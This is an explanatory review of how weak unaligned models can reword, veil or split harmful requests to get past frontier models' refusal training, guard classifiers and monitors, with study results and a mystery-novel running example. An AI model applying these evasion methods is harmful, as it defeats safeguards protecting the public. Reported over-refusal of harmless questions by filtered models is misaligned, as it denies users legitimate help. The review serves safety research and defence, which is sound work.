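# Rewording by weak unaligned models and the safeguards of frontier AI models

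## Filters around a model, and what a rewriting model does to them

Frontier AI models are the most capable large language models at any given time. The companies that run them use safeguards to keep the models from helping with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of these safeguards estimate how likely the text of a user's request or the model's answer is to be harmful. A person can try to get past them by rewording a request without changing what it asks for, and a second AI model can do the rewording.

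The second model is usually open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. A *weak unaligned model* is less capable than frontier models and does not refuse harmful requests. One used for rewording is a *rewriting model*. *Laundering* means passing a request or text through a weak unaligned model so that a later safeguard is less likely to detect its harmful purpose.

Suppose a publisher offers a chatbot about a country-house mystery novel, and the only thing the chatbot must not reveal is that the gardener is the murderer. A reader who wants to know the ending can ask "Who is the murderer?" or ask which of the guests and staff would be unable to come to a reunion a year after the book ends. An honest answer to either question gives away the ending.

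### The layers

One safeguard within the model itself is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests that its policy forbids. In describing its GPT-5 models, OpenAI called this a strong mitigation for openly malicious prompts but a brittle one when the prompt obscures the user's goal. The publisher's chatbot might have learned from thousands of examples to refuse "Who is the murderer?" and still answer the reunion question, because no training example resembled that question. OpenAI has been moving from flat refusals to what it calls safe completions, where the model may answer a sensitive question in general terms.

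Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a guard model, which is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes it as a single-purpose classifier that never chats with the user or completes tasks. A guard model can be an input classifier, which judges the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or an output classifier, which judges the main model's answer without the prompt. The output classifier is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. If the reunion question gets past the input classifier and the chatbot replies that the gardener is in prison for murder, the output classifier can still stop the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier at Anthropic that updates its score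 with every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can cut an answer off midway.

But the chatbot might also reply, "Everyone except the man with the roses," which gives away the plot only when read with the question. An exchange classifier deals with this by judging the answer together with its prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted one at Anthropic after testers got answers past the older output classifier by having innocuous words replace sensitive ones.

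Companies combine these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection of misuse after the fact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and automated checks for unsafe patterns across several conversations. A stateful monitor is a safeguard that evaluates a user's requests together over time. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, the public model it launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, and can block an answer before it starts or partway through. The user then usually gets a reply from a less capable Claude model.

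Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the stack "defense in depth", meaning that no layer is perfect but together they make misuse very difficult. Stacking helps less when the layers fail on the same requests. Two filters that each miss 30% of spoiler questions would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent. That figure is optimistic for two text filters that learned from similar examples, because an oblique question that escapes one is likely to escape the other. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifier scores, which were more correlated between two text classifiers than between a text classifier and a simple detector attached to the main model's internal activity.

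Because safeguards are stacked, a rewording that gets past one layer in a study will not necessarily get past all the layers in a product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get round a model's safeguards. These tests were run on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure only refusal training.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

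A classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks any request or answer that scores above a threshold. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Some evaluations, such as the one by Artificial Analysis, instead report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

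Say the publisher tests its input filter on ten questions, with invented scores between 0 and 1. The five spoiler questions score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Five harmless questions, about the setting or the author, score 0.70, 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. No threshold separates the two groups. Suppose a rewriting model then rephrases the spoiler questions, and each of their scores falls by 0.30.

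| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate, original wording | Miss rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0% | 20% |

A publisher that refuses to annoy innocent readers has to choose the top row, where two in five spoiler questions get through even without rewording. Rewording also does the most damage in that row. Other numbers could produce a different pattern, but the higher the threshold, the less a harmful item's score has to fall for the item to get through.

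Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive item, here a spoiler question, above a random negative one, here a harmless question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The publisher's filter scores the spoiler question higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.88. After the rewording, it does so in 16 of 25, an AUC of 0.64. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but its average includes thresholds that no provider would use. Even before the rewording, with an AUC of 0.88, the filter misses 40% of spoiler questions at the only listed threshold that flags no harmless questions.

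Nearly all of real providers' traffic is harmless, so they work near that strict end, where a filter has to let borderline items through. Sharma and colleagues list a low false positive rate among the conditions for deploying a classifier, since blocks frustrate legitimate users. Their system raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic.

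For Fable 5, Anthropic instead set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would pass. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, within days of the launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut such biology-related switches by about 85%. Rather than only moving the threshold, the company rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content and retrained the classifier on new data. A classifier that separates the two groups better can both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing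 the other.

### Wording and meaning

Surface form is the particular words, style and language used to express a meaning. "Who is the murderer?" and the reunion question differ in surface form, but for the publisher's purposes they share a meaning, because the same fact answers both. An ideal spoiler filter would give them the same score. An actual filter is trained on examples, and the spoiler questions among them probably contained words like "murderer", "ending" and "who did it". Those words predict the label well enough that the filter may come to rely on them and give a low score to a spoiler question that lacks them.

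Filters that rely on particular words also block some harmless requests. One might block the question "Did the author murder the pacing in chapter nine?", for example. Developers test for this error with datasets such as XSTest, one of those that Artificial Analysis used. It contains 250 safe prompts built around words that often appear in unsafe requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts. A filter that did badly on both sets would be reacting to vocabulary.

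Some rewordings change the meaning. If the rewriting model turns "Who is the murderer?" into "Is this a satisfying mystery?", the new question passes the filter, but the answer is useless to someone who wanted to know the ending. Laundering works only to the extent that the rewording hides the purpose from the filter while still leading the main model to give an answer that serves it.

### Where the weak model can stand

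A weak model can be used in three places relative to the safeguarded one. The first is before it, where the weak model rewords the request, which tests the safeguarded model's refusal training and the input classifier. The reunion question is an example.

The weak model also divides the task into parts that each look harmless, which is known as decomposition. The reader's helper might suggest asking the chatbot who had a key to the greenhouse, who inherits the house, and which characters have no alibi for Thursday evening. Any reader might ask any one of these questions. The harmful meaning is spread over several messages instead of disguised in one, so a filter that judges them one at a time has little to detect.

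A weak model placed after the safeguarded model can assemble partial answers into a whole, or restore a veiled answer to plain language, so that "the man with the roses" becomes "the gardener". This placement matters for the output classifier because the safeguarded model never has to write the harmful text in plain form. The placements are easy to combine. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies a set-up in which the attacker sends harmless-looking sub-questions to a strong model and has a weak one put together the final answer.

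An aligned model makes a poor helper because it has to read the harmful request to disguise it. A model trained to protect the novel's ending would refuse to rephrase "Who is the murderer?", or would return a version with the point removed. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When Sharma and colleagues needed harmful examples to train their classifiers, they used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be helpful but not harmless, and even then they had to filter out stray refusals. But when Brown and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, to rewrite biology and cybersecurity questions into more unsafe ones, it complied for many of them. So aligned models tend to refuse to help with rewriting, but there are gaps where a developer's safety training was thin. With a weak unaligned model, the user doesn't have to look for those gaps, and because the model can run on the user's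 own machine, no provider sees the original request.

### How available such models are

By late 2026 unaligned models are easy to get, as WNYC reports in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Some open-weight models barely refuse even as released. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a series of tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards by jailbreaking or by fine-tuning (a short course of further training), and the developer cannot recall the weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

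Open-weight models are weak only relative to the frontier, and the best of them trail it by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a general index. By this measure, on December 3, 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The lag is longer on cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, so figures from public tests may understate the lag somewhat.

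A few months' lag hardly affects how well a model can reword a paragraph, but it matters a good deal to what the person gains by going to the frontier model at all.

### Misuse uplift

Brown and colleagues call that gain misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks T, it is the share that a person completes by attacking the strong, safeguarded model, minus the share that the weak model completes when simply asked:

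Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

If the weak model alone completes 12 of 100 hard tasks, and the weak and strong models together complete 47, the uplift is 35 percentage points. If the strong model, asked directly, refuses nearly everything and completes 3, the uplift is minus 9 points, and the person would have done better using the weak model alone. If the weak model completes 81 of 100 easy tasks and the two together complete 86, the attack succeeds far more often than on the hard tasks, but the uplift is only 5 points.

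The easy case is common in research. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, after a simple jailbreak. A high success rate on these requests shows that a filter failed, but is little evidence of whether the failure gave anyone a new ability. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes the same comparison as "capability gain", with a low score where weaker, widely available models can already do the job. Uplift can also shrink without any improvement in the filters, because r_weak rises as open-weight models catch up, while the number of harmful tasks a person can complete stays the same or grows.

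## Three views of how serious the problem is

Researchers disagree about how much danger rewording adds, and their arguments fall into three groups. The *wording view* is that today's safeguards react to alarming words, so removing those words removes most of the protection. The *training view* is that only poorly trained filters have this weakness, and a company can train better ones at an acceptable cost. The *decomposition view* is that wording is secondary, because a person can divide a task between a weak model and a strong one so that no single message is harmful. The researchers don't use these names, and some have made arguments that support more than one view.

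### The wording view

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examine refusals, starting with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that developers widely use to test whether a model refuses. They found that both were full of "triggering cues", expressions with an openly negative or sensitive connotation, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". People trying to hide their intent rarely use such wording. Many of the requests were also near-copies of each other, so a model could do well on the tests by learning to refuse a fairly small range of sentences.

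Their argument has two main premises. The first is that models refuse the requests in these collections but comply with most of them once a rewrite removes the cues and keeps the purpose. The second is that real attackers have good reason to leave the cues out. If both are true, the cues cause most of the refusals, and test scores overstate how safe a model is against real attackers. Golchin and Wetter suspect that companies' private tests and training data rely on similar cues, because a method they designed using only public collections worked on models from many developers.

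However, besides changing vocabulary, some of the rewrites moved a request from the real world into an invented setting, so a model that complied may have misjudged the setting. Golchin and Wetter also tested whole models, so their results don't show whether separate filters have the same weakness.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded models' answers instead of users' requests and found that a guard model's score could change sharply while the meaning stayed the same. In one example, a guard model rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as unsafe, although both are refusals. The word "unsafe" probably explains the difference. In a related workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, they attribute such swings to "spurious features rather than true semantic understanding".

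### The training view

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic have made the fullest case for the training view. They consider what someone without scientific training would need from a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. This person can't check the model's claims, so the answers have to be reliable. The project has many steps, so the model has to give specific, detailed help with most of them, and a rewording that gets one answer through is not enough.

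A defence should therefore aim to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. The definition covers automated strategies, so a rewriting model would count if it could disguise most questions about chemical weapons and still get detailed answers.

The next premise is that a classifier can learn to recognise forbidden content in many wordings if its training data include such variety. Sharma and colleagues write a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules on which kinds of content to permit and which to block. A language model generates examples of each kind. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the examples while preserving their meaning.

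The publisher of the mystery novel could do the same. Its rules would permit questions about the setting and forbid questions whose answers identify the murderer. If it reworded its examples in enough ways, many spoiler questions would lack the word "murderer" and some harmless ones would contain it. Because the word would then predict the label poorly, the filter would have to learn something else. When a new way to disguise spoiler questions appeared, the publisher could add examples of it and retrain the filter.

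The remaining premise concerns the burden of safeguards, which includes the computing they use and the honest users they block. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this burden by having a classifier that needs little computing screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

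The conclusion is that companies can reduce the danger from rewording to a tolerable level, but not eliminate it. Cunningham and colleagues observe that disguising a request tends to make the strong model's answers worse, though how much worse varies widely. They expect attackers to find disguises that do less harm to the answers.

The premise about universal jailbreaks applies better to weapons than to some other harms. A reader who wants to know how the mystery ends needs only one good answer, so a filter that blocks 95 of 100 rewordings won't stop a reader willing to try all 100.

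### The decomposition view

In the other two views, the strong model receives a harmful request in some form. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that it can be misused without one. They reason that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. In their account, a frontier model will do the hard parts because nothing about them calls for refusal, and a weak unaligned model can do the easy ones. A person with both models can then complete tasks that neither would complete alone.

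Suppose the mystery novel is 900 pages long and the reader's weak model loses track of the plot. The reader asks the publisher's chatbot for a timetable of every character's movements on the night of the murder. The question is difficult, but any fan might ask it, and the chatbot answers without breaking its rules. The weak model then uses the timetable to name the only person who could have been in the greenhouse at the right time.

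No safeguard failed in this example, so safeguards that were harder to fool would not have helped. Jones and colleagues conclude that the risks "persist even for systems that cannot be jailbroken".

Brown and colleagues describe a real case in which people applying for remote jobs under fake identities asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. Even if a filter had interpreted each request perfectly, nothing in the request would have justified blocking it. Brown and colleagues infer that a provider has to look for misuse across a user's requests.

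Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that permitted answers can be combined into a forbidden one, and that in the worst case no filter can reliably judge what a text means. They concluded that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), Glukhov, Han and colleagues distinguish between forcing a model to produce a forbidden output and inferring forbidden knowledge from permitted ones. They call robustness to hostile prompts "fundamentally insufficient" against inference. A defence would have to limit how much permitted answers reveal, which would also withhold information from honest users.

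The argument depends on someone being able to divide the task and combine the results, a limit that Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. A model that will output any letter of the alphabet in a sense allows every possible text, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't already know how to arrange them. The weak model's ability therefore matters much more here than for rewording. Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both weak and strong models improve.

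### Where the views are compatible

The wording view and the training view can both be true, because the first mostly describes existing safeguards and the second is about what developers can build. Pinneri and Louizos argue for something close to both. They showed that guard models react to phrasing, then trained the same models to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. The models became more consistent, and some of the improvement carried over to styles absent from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk.

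Better filters can also help against decomposition. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues propose uses a guard model to score each message, keeps the user's most suspicious ones and evaluates them together. If the guard gives every part of a divided task a very low score, the monitor has little evidence to evaluate. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier helps less. It can catch a request whose pieces are scattered through one long prompt, but it would not connect pieces sent in separate conversations.

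People will presumably use the easiest method that works. If a filter reacts to particular words, rewording may be enough. If the training view is right and companies train better filters, dividing the task becomes more attractive, so the decomposition view could matter more.

These two views disagree mainly about how much safety a company gains by stopping universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues believe this would significantly reduce the risk from weapons once that risk becomes substantial, while on the decomposition view much of the risk could remain.

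### Where they part

The views lead to different predictions on five points. One concerns *AI-text detectors*, which estimate whether a model wrote a text, and *watermarks*, hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let software recognise its output. The researchers above say almost nothing about either, so the predictions in that row are inferences from their arguments.

| Disputed point | Wording view | Training view | Decomposition view |
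|---|---|---|---|
| How much does rewording weaken safeguards? | A lot, for most models and filters | A lot for ordinary filters, little for classifiers trained on many rewordings | The size of the drop says little about the danger |
| Do results on detectors and watermarks carry over? | Largely | Only to poorly trained filters | They miss the main risk, which involves several texts |
| How much does a reworded request still yield? | Nearly everything | Less, and often too little for serious harm | Full answers to the harmless parts, with losses in assembly |
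| Can filters learn meaning? | Current ones mostly haven't | Well enough to be useful | Perhaps, but harmless parts would still pass |
| Is a single message the right thing to judge? | Yes, if the filter judges its meaning | Mostly, if the filter sees prompt and answer together | No, the provider has to judge requests over time |

Recent studies give some support to both the wording view and the training view on the size of the drop. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that small wording changes often flipped models' answers between safe and unsafe when a request had both harmless and harmful uses. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), paraphrases drew harmful answers from every model more often than the main wording did, but the difference was tiny for the models that failed least. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*,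 found no kind of rewording that was worst for every model, although answers to individual requests flipped in both directions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Rewording the user's request in English barely affected the general-purpose models, which fits the training view, but it affected purpose-built guards more. The action being judged stayed the same, so this was an easier test than one where the rewording disguises the harmful content itself.

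Detector results are closely comparable to results for harm filters only if the filters rely on wording in practice, as the wording view holds. A paraphrase can erase the signs of authorship that a detector uses without making the text less useful. But a harm filter is supposed to detect harmful meaning, which the attacker needs to keep.

Researchers may disagree about how useful the answers to reworded requests are because they studied different kinds of disguise. Golchin and Wetter counted an attack as successful only if the answer was practical as well as unsafe, and most of their rewrites met that standard. Cunningham and colleagues measured large losses in answer quality, but they used heavier disguises that broke the request into fragments and made the model obscure its answer. A fluent paraphrase should reduce quality less, because the strong model still receives a clear question and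 can answer in plain language.

Researchers can test whether a filter has learned meaning by giving it kinds of rewording absent from its training. They also need to check that it still separates harmful texts from harmless ones, because a filter that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent across rewordings. Pinneri and Louizos found that one of their simpler training methods pushed guard models towards rating everything as safe.

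Testing whether filters should judge messages one at a time requires measuring misuse uplift when the filters work as intended, not how often attacks get past them. If the uplift is still large even though each message is harmless by itself, the provider needs to connect messages, which requires knowing which ones come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume the provider can know this, but an attacker may use several accounts.

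## How far rewording weakens refusals and input filters

Estimates of how much rewording weakens a model's refusals range from almost nothing (Zhou and colleagues) to more than 80 percentage points (Golchin and Wetter). Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of rewording they used and what they counted as a failure.

### One rewording at a time

Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. They prepared five versions of each request: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A language model wrote the indirect questions, and translation software and simple rules produced the other rewordings. Every model tested received the same texts, so its score could not depend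 on how well it rewords requests or whether it refuses to reword them.

The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the frontier of late 2026. A sixth model, Claude, judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it contained usable harmful content. Its labels mostly matched those of a person who independently labelled 185 of the answers. Cohen's kappa for unsafe answers was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

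Rewording barely changed the average rate of unsafe answers across the five models, which was between 8% and 13% for every wording. The researchers compared each reworded version with the standard one for each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Five of those were decreases in unsafe answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini, which gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests in standard English and 13.5% in Chinese. Few answers changed in any single comparison, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

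Some of the decreases may not be real gains in safety. The judge found that the harmful intent survived in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. If a rewording turns a harmful request into an abstract question, a harmless answer is little evidence that the model's safeguards work. The researchers also cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71% of requests in standard English and only 59% in Chinese, yet its rate of unsafe answers fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many of its extra Chinese answers evidently contained nothing the judge considered useful for causing harm.

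Results for individual requests varied more than the averages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. A model can answer the same text differently on different runs, so some of these changes might have happened without rewording. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers were worded differently, but no request went from safe to unsafe in either model. Rewording therefore seems to have caused the changes, at least at the low-randomness setting used in the experiment.

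The experiment tested each model together with any filters its provider ran alongside it, so the results don't show whether a safe answer came from refusal training or from a filter.

### Several tries

A person with a rewriting model can try many wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording, 14.3% as paraphrases, 7.8% in Chinese, 6.5% in mixed language and 7.3% as indirect questions. If these failures were independent, the chance that a request would draw five safe answers would be

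0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927 ≈ 0.583

so about 42% of requests would draw an unsafe answer at least once. The observed figure was 27.8%. It falls only to 25.9% without the rewordings that had lost the harmful intent. The same calculation for the other models also gives far too high a figure:

| Model | Unsafe, standard wording | Unsafe, worst single wording | Unsafe in at least one of five, observed | Unsafe in at least one of five, if independent |
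|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

The difference arises because the models tended to fail on the same requests regardless of wording. Suppose the mystery publisher's chatbot reveals the ending whenever a question involves the greenhouse, but never when it involves the will. Asking either question in five ways gives a reader no better chance of learning the ending than asking it once. Extra wordings help only where the chatbot's behaviour depends on the phrasing.

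The requests that each model answered unsafely only partly overlapped from one wording to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly twice as many requests unsafely in at least one wording as it did in the single wording that drew the most unsafe answers. Testing one randomly chosen wording would reveal, on average, only 37% of these requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The correlation between results for different wordings helps the defender, even though correlated errors weaken stacked filters. Someone whose first wording fails is less likely to succeed with the next one than the average success rate suggests. A provider therefore can't estimate the effect of repeated tries from a single-try rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate was about 10% per wording, which would imply an 88% chance of success within 20 independent tries. If the model refuses some requests in nearly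 every wording, the true figure would level off well below that, but the provider has to test many wordings to find out where.

Testing only the standard wording makes the models look safer than they are. Averaged over the five models, one wording revealed 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one of the five wordings, and three wordings revealed 85%. These percentages apply only to this set. Three of the four rewordings used the same translation software, which may explain part of the overlap. A rewriting model that varied its vocabulary, structure and framing more widely might produce less correlated tries, so 27.8% is not an upper limit.

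### Why Golchin and Wetter found so much more

Golchin and Wetter found that a single rewording raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. After a few more attempts, the success rate was at least 90% for every model.

The choice of models explains little of the gap with Zhou and colleagues, because three models appear in both studies. One of them, GPT-4o, failed on 81% of the first rewordings from AdvBench and 89% of those from HarmBench. In the other study it failed on at most 7% of requests in any one wording and 12% across all five. The number of attempts also explains little of the gap, because most of the increase came with the first rewording. Later attempts raised the averages to 96% and 92%.

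The type of rewording probably matters most. Translation software isn't designed to hide what a request is about, and a Chinese word for "steal" is as alarming as the English one. Golchin and Wetter tried to remove such cues, and some of their rewordings also changed the setting.

The two studies also judged answers differently. Zhou and colleagues chose a judge from a company whose models they weren't testing and asked it a yes-or-no question about usable harmful content. Golchin and Wetter used the same commercial model to write the rewordings and judge the answers, although they also compared its judgments with people's. They counted an answer as a success if it reached the top three of five grades for both harm and practicality. The judge could allow for reasonable adjustments when deciding whether the details would work in the real world. Answers could also be sixteen times as long as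 in Zhou and colleagues' study, which left more room for harmful detail.

Zhou and colleagues checked intent by comparing each rewording with the original request, so they could exclude those that had changed its purpose. Golchin and Wetter checked the answer instead, instructing the judge to rate it as safer if it no longer served the original purpose. That check should catch many failed rewordings, but it depends on the judge detecting when a rewording has drifted from that purpose, and the same model did the rewording. A more lenient judge could explain part of the gap, but only an extremely lenient one could explain most of it.

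Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found more evidence that the type of rewording matters. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, they tested 15 open-weight models on harmful requests that other researchers had already reworded. The typical model refused 65% of requests with surface changes such as slang, misspellings or technical terms, but only 5% of those presented with a legitimising argument. Both figures are based on the same models and the same definition of refusal.

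However, that definition counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit checked 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers under this rule, and only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Across all the types of rewording, the typical model refused 32% of harmful requests. If the audit's proportion held for the remaining 68%, between 6% and 7% of the reworded requests would have drawn harmful help. This rough estimate is much closer to what Zhou and colleagues found than one would expect from the refusal rates. A drop in refusals can therefore greatly overstate the rise in harmful answers.

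The results suggest that translating or lightly paraphrasing a request does little on average, while rewording that targets alarming cues can remove most refusals. It is less clear what a weak unaligned model could do, because a model at or near the frontier wrote Golchin and Wetter's rewordings, and none of these studies repeated the experiment with a weaker one. Rewording a short request is an easy task for models in 2026, so a weaker model might do nearly as well.

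### Guard models on their own

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested filters without a main model. They gave 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts to 13 guard models and to a general-purpose model, Mistral, with two sets of moderation instructions. They then altered the prompts, for example by misspelling words or disguising keywords.

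The alteration most like laundering was the *veiled expression*, which conveys a request through euphemism, metaphor or ambiguous language. The researchers wrote these by hand because earlier automatic methods had often changed the meaning. Almost every filter missed many more unsafe prompts in veiled form:

| Filters | Miss rate, original wording | Miss rate, veiled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (4 versions) | 0–1% | 3–9% |
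| Llama Guard and variants (6) | 0–14% | 21–50% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 39% |
| Mistral (2 sets of instructions) | 2–13% | 36–38% |
| ShieldGemma (2 versions) | 26–28% | 49–51% |

The average miss rate, excluding Granite Guardian, rose from 9% to 39%. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads in early 2025, went from missing 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts to missing 32. These figures are imprecise because there were so few prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 32% miss rate is about 24% to 42%.

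IBM's Granite Guardian models still caught nearly all unsafe prompts that contained misspellings, but they also flagged more safe prompts when those were misspelled. They flagged 1% to 3% of safe prompts in the original wording. With one typing error in each keyword, they flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the model version and the type of error. When similar-looking characters replaced some letters, the models flagged more than 90% of safe prompts.

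A filter that blocks all strange-looking text will catch harmful requests written that way, even if it can't interpret them. The mystery publisher could do the same by blocking every question with a spelling mistake. This would stop misspelled requests for spoilers, but it would also block a question about the author from someone who made a typo on their phone.

This explanation may not apply to Granite Guardian's results on veiled expressions, because these are ordinary English and don't look strange the way misspelled words do. The models may be better at recognising indirect requests, or they may flag indirect language in general. Bassani and Sanchez didn't write veiled versions of the safe prompts, so their results don't include the false positive rate needed to distinguish these possibilities. They also caution that good results on 100 very unsafe prompts may not carry over to subtler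 ones.

Developers have since built guards specifically for disguised text, but alterations still affect them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that one such guard missed 4.1% of harmful requests in clean text and 12.3% in altered text. Its false positive rate also rose, from 1.6% to 13.9%, so moving the threshold would not bring both error rates back down.

Mishra and colleagues found something similar for Llama Guard 3. Its AUC was 1.000 on ordinary test prompts and 0.811 on prompts with misleading wording. The second set was deliberately difficult because it included both harmless requests with violent-sounding words and disguised harmful requests.

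The researchers then set Llama Guard 3's threshold so that it flagged about 4.5% of harmless prompts, the same share that the typical model refused. It caught 40% of the harmful prompts, while a simple classifier that scored prompts by their words and word pairs, trained on 4,000 examples, caught 24%. Llama Guard 3 therefore seems to detect more than vocabulary, but it still missed most of the harmful prompts in this set. It would probably catch even fewer at the thresholds providers often use, which flag fewer harmless prompts.

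Bassani and Sanchez didn't send the prompts to a main model, so their miss rates don't measure the chance of getting a harmful answer. Their comparison also covered only English and mostly models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Harmless requests in different words

Rewording can also make a model refuse an acceptable request. Zhou and colleagues applied their rewordings to the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts were answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this happened more often than rewording turned a safe response to a harmful request into an unsafe one.

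The results fit better with models being unstable near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests than with rewording simply making them more permissive, which should rarely cause new refusals. The safe and harmful prompts covered different topics, though, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) examined contradictory refusals in more detail. They built a collection of about 10,000 prompts that were meant to be harmless but resembled unsafe ones, with several paraphrases of each. Refusal rates ranged from 2% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B, a much older model.

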